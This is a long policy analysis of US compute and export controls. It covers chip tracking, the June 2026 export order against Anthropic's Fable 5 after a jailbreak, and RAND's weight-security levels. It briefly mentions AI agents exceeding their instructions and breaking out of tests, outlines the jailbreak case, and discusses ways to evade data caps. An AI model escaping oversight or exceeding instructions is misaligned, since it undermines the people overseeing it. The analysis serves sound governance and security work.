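Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", have also spread through the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires overseas data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. BIS was already attaching such duties to individual licences before November. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) observes that the administration had declined to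 enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but was applying many of its requirements case by case. Its approvals for some Middle Eastern countries, for example, came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The companies that carry out these checks generally keep the results. BIS sees them when someone applies for a licence or when it investigates. For H200s sold to China, the Chinese buyer must screen remote users, so a company that BIS has reason to distrust holds the most detailed records.

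All these checks are meant to establish who the customer is, and in particular whether it is Chinese or subject to other restrictions, but they needn't reveal what it is computing. A data centre could comply fully without knowing that one of its American tenants was training a frontier model.

BIS once went a little further, in the AI Diffusion Rule. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a "red flag" in the rule's guidance, meant to help cloud providers inside the United States recognise possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS was concerned with this training only because the finished model might leave the country. It has since repealed the control on model weights that the red flag supported.

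### Finding a chip by signal delay

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to be able to show that their chips have not gone to China. One method is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took.

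Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The time covers the journey in both directions, so:

distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds and the signal travelled no faster than it does in fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. It could also be farther away if someone used a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore use the higher speed, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

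Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China, even if the signal travels by radio. Ruling out China from a server in Hanoi is harder. The border is only about 150 kilometres away, so the answer would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, or one millisecond if the inspector allowed for radio. Signals to several servers can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

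The method can rule out locations for a chip, but a slow response proves very little, since a smuggled chip in Hainan and a legitimately used chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection could produce the same reading. The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it could have a device in Singapore respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It would be easier to disconnect the chip, and the inspector would then know only that it had stopped responding.

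Part of the technology is already on sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025. Customers can use it to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

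The most detailed legislative text is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department choose among signal checks, on-site audits, written confirmation from a trusted company that all chips are accounted for, and other methods. Commerce could also record the location and current user of every exported chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips.

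The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any of this to chips in the United States. This limit is purely legal, since the same software could run on a chip in Tennessee. Location would be the least useful part of the record for domestic oversight, because large data centres can be found by satellite without a signal check. The number of chips and the name of the user would matter more. A company with 100,000 H100s at one site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, at 40 per cent of full speed. A domestic register would therefore identify the companies capable of such a run, but it would not show whether any of them had started one.

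### Licences on the chip

Some researchers would build the limits into the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to have a "pause button" that stops training runs that exceed a set amount of computing. One mechanism they discuss is offline licensing, in which a digital licence allows a chip to do a certain amount of computing. When the owner has used that up, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new licence, which doesn't require an internet connection. Another mechanism lets a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that an owner can't combine many small clusters into a large one.

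Licensing would provide much better information than location checks, because the issuer would know who had requested computing power, how much, and when. The issuer could also refuse requests. But licensing would concentrate a great deal of power in the issuer, and a flaw in the system could disable chips that hospitals or banks relied on. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready for use. Congress is not asking for them either. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" or any location check that needs physical changes to a chip.

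As of early December 2026, the sources of information looked like this:

| Source | What it yields | Who holds the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of chips sold for US use | One total for each product | The seller, and BIS when it reviews a licence | Required of companies that sell H200-class chips to China |
| Reports on shipments to American-owned buyers | Chips that US companies receive in five countries | The exporter and BIS | Required since November 2026 |
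| Customer checks at overseas data centres | Identity and ownership of customers | The data centre | Required since November 2026 |
| Customer checks at US cloud providers | Identity of foreign customers, and their large training runs | The provider, with some reports to Commerce | Proposed in January 2024, never final under Biden |
| Reports on domestic training runs | Plans, security measures and test results | BIS | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
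| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Chip performance and approximate location | The customer | Exists, voluntary |
| Record of exported chips | Location and user of each chip | Commerce | Proposed, and optional for Commerce |
| On-chip licensing | Who wants how much computing power | Whoever issues the licences | Proposed by researchers |

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a government could get developers to cooperate by allowing only companies that join a domestic oversight scheme to accumulate the newest chips in the numbers a frontier training run requires. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, after Trump had revoked the order it was meant to build on.

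The scheme would become stricter in stages:

1. Developers notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they need a regulator's approval.
2. They report how they protect the training process and the model weights, and the required protections become stricter over time.
3. Large data centres report how their chips are used, and auditors check the reports, in time through inspections.
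4. Independent testers examine the model, and a regulator decides whether the developer may release it.

Belfield expects the burden to be small because few companies can afford frontier training, and they do it only once or twice a year. He also points out that a government would have few suppliers to deal with, since many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide. Each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59. Denying a company chips prevents it from training the model, whereas a fine comes only after the damage.

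BIS could not run this scheme under export law, because Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips in Texas. Congress would have to create a licence for large domestic purchases. In the meantime, BIS has limited leverage because American companies also build data centres abroad. It already makes the exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia conditional on reports about shipments. It could try to add another condition, such as disclosure of the buyer's large training runs in the United States. Courts might well question whether those training runs are relevant to smuggling in Malaysia, and a developer could avoid the condition by keeping its new chips in the United States.

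The bargain would also work slowly on developers that already own hundreds of thousands of chips. They could refuse to join and carry on for a year or two. Their position would weaken with each new generation of chips if rivals that had joined were getting the better hardware.

### Would the threshold keep working?

Gupta and Reddie's objection that computing power is a poor stand-in for danger also applies at home, and it grows stronger as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

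If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take roughly 4.4 × 10^24 after three years. The 760 H100s that needed more than ten years for the original run would need less than six months, and the developer would be far below the reporting threshold.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the computing threshold whenever a model matches earlier results on a broad set of tests with less computing. They note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a vote of the full Parliament. But each reduction brings in more companies, and the case for a computing threshold rests partly on its covering so few. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time, because growing computing budgets would otherwise bring ordinary developers under it.

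A better defence of the threshold is that it only has to cover the most advanced models. New dangers will probably appear in those models first, and the leading developers will keep using the most computing power for as long as it improves their models. A high threshold that rises with the computing power they use would give the government early notice of new dangers, but it would not cover the smaller developers who reproduce the same abilities two years later.

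### Privacy and the chip industry

Usage reports from data centres could expose trade secrets and the activities of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Belfield suggests limiting this risk by collecting very little data. He cites a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for an auditor to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is being used for.

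Random checks can be efficient. If a developer had secretly assigned 5 per cent of its supposedly idle chips to such a run, 60 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of those chips, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. However, a commercial data centre tries to keep its chips busy. When nearly all of them are in use, the auditor has to know which work is legitimate, and that requires some of the information the method was meant to keep private.

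Chip companies have resisted even the location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do it, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Fleet Intelligence and the simplicity of the method make his account more plausible.

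The Chip Security Act has wide support, with a 42 to 0 vote in the House committee (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), but its requirements have become weaker. The original Senate bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips (U.S. Congress). According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the House committee's March 2026 version allowed a year, and improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quotations from the bill support the point. Rehman also objects that inspections are only one option and need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

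Huizenga's June text is looser still. It says that the final rule "may include" a duty to report chips whose location nobody can confirm, where the March version said "includes". Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers had not addressed competition from foreign chips. These concessions apply to exported chips, for which the argument for tracking is strongest, so a proposal to track chips inside the United States would probably face more opposition.

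### What a training report leaves out

A model's danger depends on what its developer does with it after training as well as on the training itself. Mehta points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before release, and that rules attached to products mostly don't apply at that stage. He proposes a measure of the harm a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

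Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1 that compare the model with the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations and with an autonomy of 0.9 might have a reach of 0.01 in a sealed test environment, which gives a score of 9 × 10^23. If the developer then connects it to the company's code and computing systems, its reach might rise to 0.5 and its score to 4.5 × 10^25. These values are illustrative, but in this example the risk score grows fiftyfold without new training or chips. A report on the training run would show the number of operations but not the model's autonomy or reach.

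Data-centre usage reports would help a little, since they could show that a developer was devoting a large share of its chips to an unreleased model. Mehta instead proposes that developers and outside testers report dangerous capabilities, signs of loss of control and security breaches to a government clearing house. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, with BIS receiving the reports and CAISI doing the technical evaluation. It would use BIS as an institution, but the information would have to come from people who had examined the models, not from chip counts.

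Similarly, a government can know about a training run without knowing whether it is safe. Two developers could file identical reports on runs of the same size, at similar sites and with equally good security, and one of the resulting models could be badly misaligned. Supporters of reporting reply that a government can't examine a model it has never heard of. Belfield recalls that before the 2023 order, governments learned of new frontier models when developers announced them or chose to give notice. Advance notice would at least let testers know which models to examine while there was still time to make changes.

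Belfield would therefore use the threshold as a trigger for safety cases and tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that testing is adequate, because tests for known dangers don't reveal unknown ones, and they would use the threshold to halt training altogether. Both approaches need an authority that can refuse permission for a training run. BIS's power to block chip exports to countries such as Malaysia does not extend to training runs in the United States.

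## What happened when export controls were used on an American model?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to take two of the most capable American models offline in an evening, although that law gives the government no say over what an American company trains in the United States. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Because the two share one underlying model, anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos.

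### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in and competes with Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique that gets past the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Senior officials urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model in three calls, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, which summarised Politico's reconstruction of events. He asked for more time and information but wouldn't commit to taking it down. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. (Axios, 2026, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

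Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. BIS had regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to a customer in Toronto and to a German engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's office.

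Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Two more letters then undid the first:

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | Both models offline worldwide |
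| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change | Mythos 5 returns to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Fable 5 returns to the public on 1 July |

The second letter was an exemption rather than a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it covered more than 100 American institutions. The less guarded model therefore came back first, to users the government had approved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

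In return for the third letter, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

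Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99 per cent of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's side the next day. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and he described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. He also said Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

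An unnamed official had already given a second reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. A patch to Fable 5 would deal with Sacks's complaint but would not give the government that time. The official's reason would also justify holding back any model with similar abilities, whoever made it.

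Anthropic denied that there was much to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The vulnerabilities Fable found were few, minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

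Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and concluded that the controls were harming American cybersecurity. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about the flaw itself because, as Moussouris wrote, the signatories objected to losing the models "whatever the paper says".

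The government never published its evidence. Officials on the calls cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". He said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

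Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak produced. Officials may have been more worried about what it could lead to, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. But that worry applies to every frontier model, so it can't explain why only Anthropic was known to have received a letter.

### What did Anthropic export?

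Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used it before. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in the world.

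Both provisions also require something that counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities.

The weights are the easiest case legally because they are the technology itself. A foreign employee who handles them inside the United States may well be receiving an export under the law. Customers send prompts and receive answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore have left the public service running and applied mainly to foreign staff.

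**Dangerous outputs.** Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes out such information for a user in Beijing, the rules arguably apply even though no engineer wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* made this argument before the order and named the developer as the exporter, because the developer decides who gets access and with what safeguards. It cites a Law Reform Institute test in which models from four leading American developers answered plain questions about weapons and other defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably fall under arms-export rules in at least one category.

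The outputs theory is plausible for some answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models by name and did not identify any controlled item they would help someone build. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for foreigners had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

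**Access to the running model** is the theory that fits the letter best, but it has the weakest legal support. It contradicts BIS's long-standing opinions that remote computing falls outside its rules. In 2016 BIS added that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked authority over remote use.

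Commerce's best reply is that distillation lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through ordinary use, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can often, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program. Export rules still treat giving a foreigner in the United States the source code as an export, but not giving them the finished program. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

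No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. (BIS's November rule avoids the hardest part of the question by licensing chips instead of access.)

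### What the order covered

The hazard was foreigners misusing the model, specifically for cyberattacks. The stated legal ground did not cover an American criminal using the same jailbreak, or a model that caused harm without anyone telling it to.

The order applied to an American developer, but it restricted only the developer's dealings with foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners. If the company had already verified users' citizenship and residency status, it could have obeyed the order and kept the model running for every citizen and permanent resident without fixing the jailbreak. A developer that expects a similar order has good reason to start collecting this information. Even then, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out, nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers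 to a foreigner.

The order came three days after the models went on sale. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. During training, an order like this would have kept foreign staff away from the model, but American staff could have continued working on it.

Barring foreign staff could also work against the stated purpose. Rozenshtein warned that it could lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem. Anthropic still had a new classifier within three weeks, but the exemption for its foreign employees came only after two weeks and named only Mythos 5, not Fable 5, the model with the reported fault.

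The case is most impressive for the order's binding force. Lutnick threatened "prompt" criminal and civil penalties, and a company with hundreds of millions of users complied in under five hours. None of the voluntary arrangements for testing models has comparable power. But Commerce applied no public standard, so other developers could not tell from the order what they would have to do to avoid a similar one.

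### A fast stop with no rulebook

The first argument for the order is that officials lacked alternatives, since Congress had passed no law for withdrawing a dangerous model. They had a warning from a credible source and, by their account, used a licence requirement only after a request had failed. They lifted it 18 days later. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked "diligently" to protect American security while keeping the country's lead in AI. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, losing Fable 5 for a few weeks would have been worth it.

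Supporters can also point out that Anthropic then offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended existing work, and Anthropic says it had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach in EO 14409, so the offers weren't entirely a result of the export controls. Kessler said other companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary path.

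CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, argues that the order mostly hurt people who protect networks. Their daily work is finding flaws, fixing them and testing the repairs, while attackers could turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. The evidence from Kimi K2.7 supports the point about attackers for the abilities in Amazon's paper. It does not show that they had a substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

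R Street objects to using export controls here because the controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can count and trace, and a website account involves no such goods. It also objects to selective use, since Commerce took no similar action against GPT-5.5, and warns that any later administration could use the same power against a company it disliked. Dislike of Anthropic was already a suspected motive in this case because the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate matter. Sacks denied a connection, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motive.

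Nobody outside government can determine the motive. It would have mattered less if Commerce had published a standard, because outsiders could have used it to judge whether Fable 5 and its rivals were being treated alike. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what evidence Commerce had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

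The order also seemed inconsistent with EO 14409, which the president had signed ten days earlier and which disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Rules for next time

Rasser, writing in War on the Rocks, proposes the most detailed replacement. Congress would create an AI security agency that reviewed frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and urgent warning arrived later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline.

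The response would depend on what the reviewers found. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in what a malicious user could do might lead to restricted access and closer logging. Only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. In June, a review that began on Friday evening would have ended on Monday. If Anthropic's account was right, Fable 5 would have stayed online while the company trained its new classifier.

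Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That is reasonable for a jailbreak, which another tester can try, but it would work less well for a report that a model had behaved deceptively once, in circumstances nobody could reproduce.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could act without a new law by using 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules for technologies that the government has only just decided to control. BIS could use the category to publish the abilities that concern it, and every developer would face the same test. This would deal with the complaint about selective treatment, but BIS would still have to show that letting someone use a model is an export.

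Anthropic, Amazon and other companies are working on a narrower problem, which is how to grade a jailbreak. Their draft uses four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. It might score high on the last question, since it took little more than rewording a request. With a common scale, the two sides would still have argued in June, but they would have known which fact they disagreed about.

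R Street and Rasser both want predictability, but they disagree about whether the government needs an emergency power. R Street regards vulnerabilities as a normal part of software, to be patched as they are found. Rasser thinks that some models will eventually justify a shutdown, and that officials will keep misusing other powers if they have no proper legal power to order one.

### Other companies and later incidents

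By late July, no other AI developer was publicly known to have received such a letter. OpenAI did restrict a release, but at the government's request. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and called this a "short-term step". This was two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, when such a request was evidently hard to refuse.

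Less is publicly known about what happened afterwards, because BIS does not publish "is informed" letters. The letter to Anthropic is public because Axios reported it, the company confirmed it and Bloomberg published the text. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that BIS sent more letters later, including after the incidents that summer in which AI agents exceeded their instructions.

The legal basis for the June order would in any case be a poor fit for those incidents. It requires a risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service, and no foreign customer is involved when an agent breaks out of a test on its own. Lutnick's right to act again if "circumstances change" is broad enough that Commerce could try to use it against Anthropic. But a new licence requirement would again apply to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could keep running the misbehaving model.

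## What does securing model weights prevent?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because its customers never had the model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service had already copied the weights, Lutnick's letter would not have affected that copy.

### What a thief gains

The developer of a hosted model can ban an account, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude Code in 2025, add a filter, or retrain the model after someone finds a fault. None of these measures work on a copy running on someone else's machines. Some safeguards are separate programs that run beside the model, and a thief would leave those behind. Others are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. A theft by one state could therefore give criminals or terrorists the model,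 and nobody could recall it.

Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, though they might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

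RAND cites two leading models whose weights have already leaked irreversibly, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, though it treats one of the cases as debatable.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

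| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, encryption, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
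| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, chips that protect the weights while in use |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of software flaws unknown to the defenders. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national-security agencies.

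The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore informed estimates. A developer's security also depends on its weakest point, so excellent network defences don't help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less secure server or an employee takes a bribe.

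### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level, a company can keep out criminals but not a capable state.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact grade, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and that no other frontier developer met the standard either. These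 admissions are stronger evidence than the anonymous reports because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, reached a similar estimate earlier in the year and listed recent lapses at Anthropic. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of the Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. As described, none of these lapses exposed the weights, but they were failures of ordinary security that did not require an attack by an intelligence service.

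Developers are trying to improve their security. They have been hiring from US intelligence, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Security staff from several developers have also helped to draft a standard for SL5, the highest security level. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). The project aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to need it most when AI can do nearly all AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The defences might therefore arrive just in time or slightly late.

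### A cap on outgoing data

One defence relies on the size of the weights. Stealing a frontier model means moving an enormous file, so hardware that limits how fast data leaves the building can slow the theft.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 is a useful example because its size is public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a format that stores them at four bits each. If the developer of such a model allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, a thief would need 140 days to copy it:

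- 2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 × 10^12 bits
- 11.2 × 10^12 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes
- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 140 days

(The format also stores some scaling factors, so the real file is slightly larger.)

The cap gives defenders time to notice the theft, but 140 days may not be enough. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A cap of one gigabyte a day would make the copying take almost four years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

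A thief could also halve the time by rounding each parameter to two bits, though this would make the model somewhat worse. If the developer kept copies at ten sites, each with its own allowance of 10 gigabytes, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in 14 days. The developer therefore has to count the total data leaving all its sites.

The cap is much easier to apply to an internal model than to a public service. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes a day allows more than a million and a half such answers, which is plenty for a research staff. But a public service that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people would need 600 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could use that much capacity to copy out the weights would finish in less than two and a half days.

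This is probably one reason why RAND's specialists argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some called them incredibly useful and said they didn't have to interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest reducing that output, for example by removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answer.

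In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. attacksurfaceai points out that Anthropic enforces the limits in its network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware. An intruder who took over enough of the network might be able to remove them.

Even a perfect cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or using the model without removing it. It also wouldn't protect the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some research methods. A rival who learned them would still have to train a model, but could do it with less computing power.

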